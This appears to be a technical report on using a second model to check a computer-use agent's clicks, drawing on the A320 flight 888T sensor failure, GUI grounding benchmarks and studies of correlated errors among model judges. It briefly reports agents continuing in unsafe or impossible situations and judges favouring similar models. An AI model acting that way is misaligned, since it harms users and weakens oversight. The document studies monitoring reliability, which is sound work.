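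Changing the input in this way is called re-expression, and it must leave the right answer unchanged. For example, if only the relative positions of some points matter, a program can rotate them all together. Ammann and Knight described two ways to use re-expression. In N-copy programming, identical copies of a program run on different expressions of the same input, and a vote among their results determines the output. In a retry block, the program runs once and an acceptance test examines the result. If the result fails, the program runs again on a re-expressed input, until a result passes or time runs out.

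Let *Q* be the probability that a re-expressed input still causes a failure, given that the original did. *Q* varies from input to input. If the acceptance test is perfect, a program with failure rate *p* still fails after *n* retries with an average probability of

*p* · E[*Q*ⁿ]

Ammann and Knight tried the retry block on seven known faults from the anti-missile programs. They moved every radar point a small distance in a random direction, on a map with coordinates from −40 to 40. The table gives the share of each fault's failures that remained after three retries.

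| Fault | Moved by 0.001 | Moved by 0.01 | Moved by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, 6.3, 8.1 and 8.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7.1 | 80% | 29% | 3% |
| 9.1 | 97% | 74% | 7% |
| 6.2 | 99% | 94% | 75% |

The difference comes from the size of the region of inputs on which each fault causes failure. Ammann and Knight mapped slices of these regions and found no correct answers inside them. To see the region for fault 6.3, they needed grid points a millionth of a unit apart, so almost any change to an input moved it outside the region. For fault 6.2, a spacing of 0.2 was enough, and most small changes left the input inside the region.

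Failures of successive retries are also correlated. With points moved by 0.01, one retry left 59% of the failures from fault 7.1. If a second retry had failed independently, 35% would have remained, but 43% did. An input deep inside a failure region is likely to fail on every retry, much as a difficult screen is hard for every checker.

### Flight 888T

Redundant sensors can also fail together. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the sea off Canet-Plage in southern France, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft, an Airbus A320, was on a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. It had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow and measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wings stall. BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reports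 in *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed fixed until the crash.

*Hands across the sea*, by two of the authority's investigators (David and Sartorius, 2011), traces the blockage to a rinse three days earlier. Workers had washed dust off the newly painted fuselage without protecting the sensors, and water inside two of the casings froze during the cruise. The vanes froze at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to the official findings, which Albright reprints in a case study. Both readings were right for cruising flight and became wrong only when the aircraft slowed down.

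About forty minutes later, the crew checked the automatic protections that keep an A320 from stalling. They reduced speed and waited, but the protections never activated because the flight computers were using the frozen angles. Sensor 3 still worked, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that it triggered the stall warning. By then the speed was down to 99 knots, and the recordings end 62 seconds later.

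The monitoring system hadn't warned the crew, because the two sensors had stopped at almost the same time and angle. An answer on the forum Aviation Stack Exchange explains that the A320 averages the valid readings and silently discards one that disagrees with the others. By that logic, it would have discarded the working sensor's reading and used those from the two frozen sensors.

Sensors 1 and 2 sat on opposite sides of the fuselage and fed separate air data systems, but the same rinse had damaged both. The common failure was in the first link, the source of evidence, and separate processing could not correct two wrong readings that agreed. A computer-use agent and its checker are in a similar position if both work from a screenshot taken before the page changed. They may agree that an archive box is at the click point when a bin has since replaced it.

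The aircraft did have a check based on other evidence. It calculated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel used. The frozen sensors made the two results differ, and a "CHECK GW" message (for gross weight) appeared on a cockpit display, but the crew didn't notice it. A checker that only records problems in a log could fail in the same way.

Other factors besides the frozen sensors contributed to the accident. The crew improvised the check at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus specifies 14,000, and had no special training for it. As the aircraft slowed, its automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up, and when the captain added power, the nose rose further than he could counter. The accident shows that agreement between sensors can hide a common failure, but not how often this happens.

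A US Department of Transportation rule requires software for the whole A320 family that is better at detecting several blocked sensors at once. The rule is meant to keep blocked sensors from activating the protections and pushing the nose down when nothing is wrong. An unofficial reply in a pilots' forum thread started by Rocket3837 (2023) says the new software compares each sensor's angle with the load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. Such a check can reject two sensors that agree, because it tests them against a different physical quantity.

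### From programs and sensors to learned models

Knight and Leveson's procedure works for learned models with almost no change. Their pairs differed widely, which is a reason to test the exact pair that will be used, since an average over model families could hide a combination like versions 8 and 20.

Their figures are a poor guide to what such a test would find. The two groups of programmers worked 3,000 miles apart and had varied educations, whereas two models may have been trained on many of the same web pages. Programs are also much cheaper to produce than they were in the 1980s. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have led people to experiment again with writing many programs from one specification. If one model writes all the versions, though, this is closer to asking a single student for 27 programs. Researchers also found and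 corrected all 45 faults in the anti-missile programs, but a developer has no faulty line to rewrite when a model habitually misreads a bin.

A checker can apply data diversity to screens by looking at the same icon at another size or with more of its surroundings. This may help if the misreading depends on a few blurred pixels, but will do little if the model mistakes the icon for an archive box at every size. Ammann and Knight also assumed a perfect acceptance test, which nobody has for clicks. A checker could instead compare its answers across several views, but a misreading that is the same in every view would look like a confident correct answer.

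The sensor check in the newer A320 software relies on the physical relationship between angle of attack and lift. No physical relationship links a bin icon to deletion, because the programmer chooses both the icon and what the button does.

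## Studies of where computer-use agents go wrong

Giving a checker a different way of reading the screen helps only if the agent misread the screen. A click can go wrong in five ways. The agent may misread an icon or some text, return the wrong coordinates, or choose the wrong element because it misunderstands the task or the program. The screen may change between the screenshot and the click. After the click, the agent may look at the result and not notice what the click did.

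Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately, on different models and screens, so the error rates can't be combined to break down any one agent's failures. But they do show which failures persist in strong models.

### Finding the element and hitting it

A grounding test gives a model a screenshot and an instruction that describes one element, such as a toolbar button. The answer counts as correct if the point the model returns lies inside the element's box. ScreenSpot-Pro, the standard test for high-resolution screens, has 1,581 such instructions from 23 professional desktop applications, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026).

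Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen quickly. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) notes that early reports put general-purpose vision-language models below 2%, and that by 2025 a system that repeatedly zoomed in on part of the screen had reached 61.6%. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) reports 85.3% for its own system, which consults a second model only when the first one's answers are unstable. It also cites 87.9% for GUI-Lens, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 92.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but those two figures come from other groups, whose test conditions may have differed.

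A score of 92.7% means that about 115 of the 1,581 requests went wrong. Professional programs are full of small icons and similar labels, so mistakes are probably rarer in an ordinary mail program. But a good score on this test doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. Phoulady and Phoulady's system, using different models, scored 72% on UI-Vision, a desktop test that also includes functional and spatial requests.

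A miss on such a test could mean that the model mistook one icon for another, or that it identified the right icon but placed the point badly. Indeed-UI-32B, the main model in Phoulady and Phoulady's ScreenSpot-Pro system, got 416 requests wrong when given the whole screen. It corrected 184 of them when given an enlarged crop around its first answer. The model and the screen were the same both times, so it had lacked the detail it needed either to recognise the element or to place the point. Zooming also made 42 correct answers wrong, because a crop can hide the toolbar or panel that identifies the target. A checker that sees only a close-up of the click point could go wrong in the same way.

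### Choosing between two candidates

Jahin and Parvez tried to separate finding an element from choosing it. They wrote 994 instructions in pairs. Both instructions in a pair refer to the same screenshot and reference element, but one might ask for the button to the left of "Save" and the other for the button to the right. The correct target for one is the distractor for the other, so a model that always clicks the most prominent button gets only one of the two right.

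Running 19 models on all the instructions produced 18,886 answers, most of which landed on neither element.

| Relation in the instruction | Answers outside both elements | Target chosen, among answers on either element |
|---|---|---|
| First or second in a list | 60.3% | 82% |
| Above or below | 79.2% | 90% |
| Left or right | 83.2% | 90% |
| Nearest or farthest | 92.4% | 89% |
| Visible or hidden (occlusion) | 88.1% | 55% |
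| Inside or outside (containment) | 91.9% | 55% |

The table omits alignment, the seventh relation, because its result changes with the rule for what counts as landing on an element.

People who chose between the two candidates picked the correct one 96.9% of the time across all the relations. For a fair comparison, we can count only the model answers that selected one of the two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 picked the correct one in 60 of 62 such answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 54 of 57. The strongest models therefore choose about as well as people do, but they select either candidate on only about a third of the items.

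For containment and occlusion, the choice was statistically no better than a coin toss. These figures pool all 19 models, many of them weak, and come only from screens generated by a program for the test. If the result held on real screens, an agent might confuse a button in a pop-up with one in the window behind it, and a second model could easily make the same mistake.

It's harder to say why so many answers missed both candidates. On the drawn screens, 60–76% of answers landed on or near the target, which suggests that the models had found it but placed the point imprecisely. On real screenshots, only 6–23% came that close. Jahin and Parvez also drew numbered marks on the two candidates and asked for a number instead of coordinates. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, while Claude Opus 4.7's rose only from 31% to 40%, a change that could be chance. The marks removed both the need to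 search and the need to give coordinates, so the experiment can't show which had caused the errors. Asking a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to spell out the spatial relation before answering made almost no difference.

The real screenshots came from UI-Vision. Even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 missed both candidates on them 88% of the time, which looks unusually bad next to the 72% that Phoulady and Phoulady reported on the same collection. They used other models and let them zoom in, and not every request described a spatial relation, so the 88% is a poor estimate of how often a current agent would miss.

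One source of wrong coordinates was outside the models. Some providers silently shrink large screenshots, and the model then answers in the coordinates of the smaller image. This affected 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,581 answers on ScreenSpot-Pro until Jahin and Parvez corrected for it. An agent and a checker from different companies could both fail this way if they used the same faulty conversion code.

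Fifteen of the 19 models, including all the strongest ones, also scored higher on "left of" than on "right of". Jahin and Parvez suspect that the models learnt this bias from interfaces, which tend to put important buttons on the left. Switching to another model family would probably not remove such a bias.

### Lookalikes and missing elements

*Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, directly tests the kind of confusion in the mailbox example. Its benchmark, GUI-HalluBench, has 2,000 items from phone, web and desktop screens, half in English and half in Chinese. In about 40% of the items, the screen contains both the requested element and a lookalike, such as a "Tennis" icon and a "Table Tennis" icon. In the rest, the requested element is absent, and the right answer is to say so.

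| Model | Found the right element beside a lookalike (English) | Refused when the element was absent (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (Project Mariner) | 50.7% | 71.6% |
| Claude Computer Use | 48.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 67.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 50.8% | 41.1% |
| SeeClick-9.6B | 38.3% | 25.1% |

The Gemini and Claude versions date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. The first column counts every wrong location, so it includes some badly placed answers as well as true confusions. The second column still shows a weakness that a test like ScreenSpot-Pro cannot detect, because the target is always present in that test. UI-TARS and SeeClick, which their developers trained specifically to operate screens, gave a location for most elements that were not there. Models trained mainly to return coordinates may have seen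 few training examples in which the correct response was to refuse.

This matters for how a developer words a check. Suppose the mail program has no archive button. A checker asked "Where is the archive icon?" may point to the bin, as the agent did, and the two would agree on an element that doesn't exist. The developer could instead ask "What is at (450, 320)?", which doesn't assume that there is an archive icon.

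Zhang and colleagues found that models that list a screen's elements more accurately also handle lookalike and absent elements better. This is consistent with a failure of perception, since a model that didn't notice the table tennis icon can hardly rule it out.

Models also misread screen elements when they are shown where to look. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,483 questions about screens from 292 applications. Its perception questions mark the relevant region with a red dot or box, so the models did not have to find it. The best of ten models named the right function for 85% of the marked controls. The best score on questions about state, such as whether a button was enabled, was 83%. The models dated from 2025, and the multiple-choice questions were deliberately difficult. Locating the controls more accurately would not have prevented any of these mistakes,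 but using a model with different knowledge of icons might have.

### Right reasoning, wrong action

Some agents write out their reasoning before they act, so their reasoning can be compared with their actions. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for three phone agents on three datasets. Let *a* be the action the agent took, *a*\* the correct action, and *f*(*c*) the action implied by its written reasoning *c*. Each step then falls into one of four cases.

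| | Action correct (*a* = *a*\*) | Action wrong (*a* ≠ *a*\*) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct (*f*(*c*) = *a*\*) | Both right | Execution gap |
| Reasoning wrong (*f*(*c*) ≠ *a*\*) | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

Execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps. Larger models had fewer gaps overall, but sizeable execution gaps remained even in the largest.

An agent that decides to press the archive button and then clicks the bin has an execution gap, which may come from a slip in the coordinates or may equally come from misreading the icon. The finding does show that agents often go wrong after they have decided what to do, when a check on their reasoning would not detect the error.

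The measurement depends on a model's perception. To work out *f*(*c*), Dong and colleagues gave another model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, the reasoning, the screenshot and the earlier steps. Reasoning such as "press the confirm button below" doesn't identify an action until somebody finds the button. AgentCPM-GUI-8B belongs to the same family as one of the three agents. If it and that agent both mistook the same button for the confirm button, the step would count as "both wrong" even though the reasoning was right. Dong and colleagues found high agreement between the model's judgements and human labels drawn from a sample of 1,800 steps.

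An agent can also click the right control in the wrong place. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,209 tasks that require an exact setting, such as a slider position or a date. Each task has one box around the whole control and another around the part that produces the requested setting. The best of eight models, UGround-7B, located the control in 53.0% of tasks but hit the correct part in only 22.8%. The difference was especially large for sliders. Looking up the label at the click point would not catch this error, because a volume slider is labeled "Volume" wherever the click lands on it. The checker has to compare the requested value with the value the click would set, or read the new value after the click.

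Ji and colleagues then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash two kinds of help, both of which Gemini had produced itself in an earlier call. On phone screens, a written description of the target raised its success rate only from 17.6% to 17.9%, an estimated box around the target raised it to 26.1%, and both together raised it to 29.8%. When OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the help instead, the success rate was the same on phone screens, slightly lower on web pages, and higher on desktop screens (20.9% instead of 15.4%). For this kind of error, most of the gain came from a separate attempt at locating the target, and less from using another developer's model. The models are old and the test used single static screenshots, so the percentages may not hold for newer models or live tasks.

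### Choosing the wrong element

An agent may read every label correctly and still lack the knowledge to choose the right one. Shi and colleagues describe how UI-TARS-1.5-7B tried to add a note to a presentation slide. It repeatedly inserted comments or text boxes instead of opening the Notes pane from the View menu. Once they supplied this knowledge, it could complete the task. A second model that read the screen perfectly would confirm that the agent had pressed "Insert comment", but would catch the error only if it could also distinguish a comment from a note.

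Shi and colleagues tested how much planning knowledge contributes by giving the same agent written plans for tasks in OSWorld, a test in which agents carry out whole tasks on a real desktop. The agent completed 24.8% of the tasks without a plan, 28.2% with a plan written by people, and 30.8% with a plan from OpenAI's o3. The plans evidently helped, but the agent still failed about 70% of the tasks, so a small agent like this one must have other problems too.

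Agents may also continue when they should stop. Pillai and colleagues cite a study called BLIND-ACT, in which agents carried on in 60–90% of situations that were ambiguous, unsafe or impossible. Reading the screen again wouldn't have helped if the agents had seen the problem and continued anyway.

### Screens that change, and changes that agents miss

The program keeps running while the model works on its answer. Pillai and colleagues explain that the model's reply, the mouse input, the redrawing of the window and the next screenshot happen on separate schedules, so a pop-up can appear or another window can come to the front before the click arrives. They don't measure how often this happens. Checking the screen again just before the click, like the second box check in OpenAI's sample code, guards against this. Adding a second model that sees only the old screenshot does not, because the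 change isn't in that screenshot.

After the click, part of the result may be invisible. Pillai and colleagues write the full state of the computer as *s*, which includes unsaved changes, the clipboard and the files on disk, and the screenshot as

*o* = R(*s*)

where R is whatever draws the screen. Different states can produce nearly the same picture. A saved and an unsaved document may differ by a single character in the title bar. If the pictures are identical, no model can tell the states apart from them, and a checker has to look at the file itself.

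Models also miss things that are visible. Pillai and colleagues recorded people doing office work on Linux. They showed 1,550 pairs of screenshots, each taken before and after a single action, to eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and asked what the action was. They scored each type of action with F1, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls when a model misses an action of that type or reports one that didn't happen. The best scores were 0.96 for clicks and 0.95 for typing, but only about 0.75 for drags and 0.66 for keyboard commands. No model named the exact keys for more than half of the keyboard commands.

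In another test, the models had to put three screenshots from one recording in order. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did this correctly 65% of the time. When one of the three came from a different recording, Claude Opus 4.8 identified it 97% of the time but got the whole answer right only 51% of the time. The strongest models can thus recognise a screenshot that doesn't belong to the task but still get the order of events wrong. Pillai and colleagues kept the best result from several attempts, so a single attempt might do worse.

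It is also easier to tell that a click happened than whether it did what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues asked models to judge from up to five screenshots whether a task was complete, and the best model was right 68% of the time. In one task, the agent was supposed to remove the Freeform app from the Dock, the row of icons on a Mac's screen, but it removed a different app. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered that Freeform was gone. Allowing any one of the three to veto the result would not have caught the error, although the evidence was on the screen.

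Software can at least show a model where the screen changed. The prompts in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* include both screenshots with numbered red boxes around the changed regions. In the Dock example, a box around the missing icon would have shown the models where to look, but they would still have had to recognise the app.

### Which errors a second perception could catch

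The table sorts the five errors by whether a second reading of the same screenshot could reveal them before the click.

| Error | Second reading of the same screenshot | Other evidence or help |
|---|---|---|
| Misread icon or text | Yes, if it doesn't repeat the misreading | A label from the page structure |
| Wrong coordinates | Yes, if it examines the click point | The element's box in the page structure |
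| Wrong choice of element | No | A selector that knows the task or program better |
| Screen changed before the click | No | A new screenshot or page lookup at the moment of clicking |
| Result not noticed | No, because the result doesn't exist yet | The next screen, the file or the program's own records |

Using a different model family or a different encoding for the check helps most when the agent misreads icons. Wrong coordinates need less diversity, because a model that recognises both the intended icon and the bin can detect that the click would land on the bin and reject it, even if the same model chose the coordinates.

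The two kinds of error that a second perception can catch probably make up a shrinking share of all errors. Rising scores on ScreenSpot-Pro show that the best models now find and hit most of the elements they are told to click. But Pillai and colleagues report that the best agent completes only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take a person about 1.6 hours. The failures they document include forgotten constraints, information missed partway through a task and results that the agent never checked. Reading icons more accurately would not prevent many of these failures. However, misreading a bin icon can still do more damage than forgetting a constraint if the click can't be undone.

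None of these studies reports the share of each error in one agent's everyday work, and their designers deliberately chose difficult cases. A developer can measure the limit for a particular agent with an experiment much like Jahin and Parvez's numbered marks. The developer collects the agent's wrong clicks, has a person accurately describe what was at each click point, and gives these descriptions to the checker. Even perfect reading of those screenshots would not stop the wrong clicks that the checker still approves.

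## Measurements of shared errors across model families

A developer who buys the agent and the checker from different companies hopes that the two models will misread different icons. Researchers have tested this mostly on text, by giving many models the same exam questions or the same answers to grade. Fewer studies use photographs, diagrams and visual puzzles. Both kinds of study can show how much using models from different companies tends to help, but not how often two particular models will both mistake a bin icon for an archive icon.

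### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards that keep every model's answer to every multiple-choice question. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

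For pairs of models on the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues measured how often both models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. The measure excludes questions both models got right, since any two accurate models agree on those. This is the probability that matters when a click goes ahead only if both routes select the same element.

On HELM, the average pair of models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

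Random choice is a low baseline, though. Many exam questions have one tempting wrong option, which people would also pick more often than the others. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all give the true answer and appear to share a mistake. The 60% therefore reflects the questions as well as the models. This distinction matters little for checkers, because they also face tempting wrong options, such as a bin that resembles an archive box.

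Kim and colleagues then used regression to find out which pairs agree most. For HELM, their estimates give

agreement = 0.602 + 0.022 *S* + 0.055 *A*₁ + 0.054 *A*₂ + 0.026 *A*₁*A*₂

where *S* is 1 if the same company made both models and 0 otherwise, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the models' accuracies, in standard deviations above the average. Two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of their joint errors, and two from the same company on 62%. If the companies differ but both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rises to 74%.

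The effects of a shared company and a shared base architecture were larger on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where a shared company added 6.6 percentage points to agreement between models and a shared base architecture added 7.6. One extra standard deviation of accuracy in both models added 5.0 points. Models of similar size also agreed more. For the CV ratings, the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from zero.

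Some pairs of models agreed far more often than these averages. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A developer who used one to check the other would have been using practically the same model twice, despite buying from two vendors. Two of Meta's models, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B, agreed on 97% of their joint errors. Adding image input had evidently changed the text mistakes very little.

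### Similarity after allowing for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It starts from the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers. If *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that the two models give to option *o*, the observed agreement is

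*c*_obs = average over all questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) · *p*₂(*o*)

with the sum running over the options. Two unrelated models would also agree sometimes, and accurate ones would agree often. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let every question have *m* options. The agreement expected from unrelated models is then

*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*m* − 1)

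and CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

Suppose two models look at ten screens and choose among four icons on each. Each model is fully confident every time and right on eight screens. Then *c*_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.653. The table shows four ways the models' errors, two each, could be distributed across the screens. It includes error consistency, an older measure that Goel and colleagues built on, which records only whether each model was right.

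| Where the two models err | Screens with the same wrong icon | Agreement when both are wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two screens, same wrong icons | 2 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Same two screens, different wrong icons | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.42 |
| One screen in common, same wrong icon | 1 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| No screen in common | 0 | Undefined | −0.25 | −0.15 |

CAPA is the same in the second and third rows because both pairs agree on eight screens out of ten. But if the two routes must name the same icon, the pair whose errors differ lets no wrong clicks through, while the pair that shares one error lets one through. CAPA suits general comparisons between models, but a developer also needs to count identical wrong answers.

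Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar models acting as judges were to the models they graded. Nine judges graded other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of those higher marks were deserved, because accurate judges are more similar to accurate models. With the graded model's accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored ten percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

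Kim and colleagues explain that a judge without an answer key relies on its own answer, so it accepts mistakes it would have made itself. In their data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones. A checker that approves or blocks an agent's clicks has no answer key either, so one that is weaker than the agent will also block clicks the agent got right.

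Both studies also found that the mistakes of more capable models are more similar. They used models from 2025 or earlier, but a later study of judge panels tested for the same trend in newer models.

### How many votes a panel of judges is worth

Developers often have several models judge the same answer and take a vote. If the judges' errors are correlated, the vote carries less information than the number of judges suggests. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally precise:

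*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so a panel with a correlation of 0.4 can never be worth more than 2.5 independent votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. The models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would predict less than one. Such judgements are partly a matter of opinion, but the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on RewardBench, where the judges choose between two responses and one is known to be better.

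Errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same company (about 0.44) than between two from different companies (0.39 on average). The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel fell to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same pairs of sentences.

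*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found a clearer benefit from mixing model families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested recent frontier models on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench and found no benefit from mixing families. The table compares the average correlations.

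| Study | Same family or provider | Different families or providers |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Even the largest of these differences has a modest effect in practice. If two checks each miss 10% of wrong actions, 5.8% of wrong actions get past both checks when the correlation is 0.53, and 4.1% do when it is 0.34. If the checks were independent, 1% would get past both.

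Changing the prompt helped even less than changing the model family. Kohli's judges were just as correlated when given a new prompt or a different order of possible answers, and when they reasoned step by step, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that two judges with the same prompt style were no more correlated on RewardBench than two with different styles. In all these variants the judges saw the same evidence and gave the same kind of verdict, so the results don't rule out a gain from having a checker describe an icon before it learns what the agent intended.

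### Strong judges and weak ones

Hossain and colleagues found the strongest dependence among the most accurate models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 each chose the better response 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

The cause of the correlation between frontier models' errors is unclear. The correlation barely changed when Hossain and colleagues controlled for how hard the smaller models had found each item. Further training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, didn't reproduce it and slightly lowered the correlation among three small models. Wrong reference labels may explain part of it. A judge that is right 92% of the time makes about 32 errors on 400 pairs, and a handful of wrong labels would count as shared errors for all three frontier models.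 Hossain and colleagues found little change when they flipped some labels at random, but they tested this on the small models, which make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect on the correlation.

By contrast, the correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07. That appears to make a small model an excellent second check. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time. For two judges with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula for joint misses becomes

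P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

and the average figures from the study give the following results.

| Pair | Error rates | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier and a small open-weight model | 11% and 34% | 0.07 | 4.8% |
| Two frontier models | 11% and 11% | 0.44 | 5.5% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 8% and 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% |

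The small model's extra mistakes cancel most of the benefit of its independence. Under the veto rule, it would probably also block many more correct actions. In majority votes, the three strongest models scored 93.3% on RewardBench, against 91.5% for a panel of eleven strong and small models. On a second dataset, about safe responses, the larger panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A developer who compares possible checkers by correlation alone could easily choose one that makes different mistakes from the others but too many of them.

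### Predicting shared errors from ordinary answers

Testing every pair of models on the task itself takes time, so a quicker sign of similarity would be useful. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for one in how models write. They wanted to measure generative-process diversity, their term for differences between the processes that could have produced the models' outputs. They inferred these differences from text alone because outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's internals.

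Their method relies on file compression. When two texts follow similar patterns, a compression program needs little extra space to store the second one after the first. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}

Suppose two answers compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately. Their distance is 0.25 if they compress to 1,300 bytes together and 0.75 if they compress to 1,900.

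Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Two texts can seem similar merely because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, they shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts predicted. The remaining distance reflects differences in how the models order their text.

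They then compared these distances with the models' errors on ten sets of exam, mathematics and reasoning questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that at least one model got wrong and calculated the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. In the ten-screen example, CAPA could not distinguish the two pairs, but this share is zero for the pair that chose different wrong icons and one third for the pair with one common error. They also subtracted the agreement they would expect given how popular each wrong answer was among the other 36 models. This adjusts for the tempting wrong options that complicate the interpretation of Kim and colleagues' 60% figure.

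Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning, and it was negative on all ten sets of questions. The corrected measure of shared errors fell from 0.167 in the group of pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 in the group with the least similar. Similarity of meaning alone was a very weak predictor of shared errors.

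The relationship is consistent but weak, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank. It also depends on the shuffling step. Without shuffling, models that were further apart shared slightly more errors.

Tieman and Markou call provider and architecture "weak proxies" for independence, citing the studies by Kim and Goel and their colleagues. They didn't compare those labels with their own compression measure on the same pairs of models, so we don't know whether it is a better guide than the provider. They also didn't test whether choosing models that are far apart on this measure makes a system more reliable. The measure may be less informative for checkers that look at screens, because two models can write very differently and still interpret an icon the same way.

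### Shared image encoders

Most vision-language models have an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which works from those numbers and the question. Two companies can train their own language models and still use the same encoder. For several years, many models used CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* names LLaVA, Qwen-VL, Flamingo and BLIP as models that use CLIP. In March 2025, *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* still described CLIP as the encoder in most large vision-language models.

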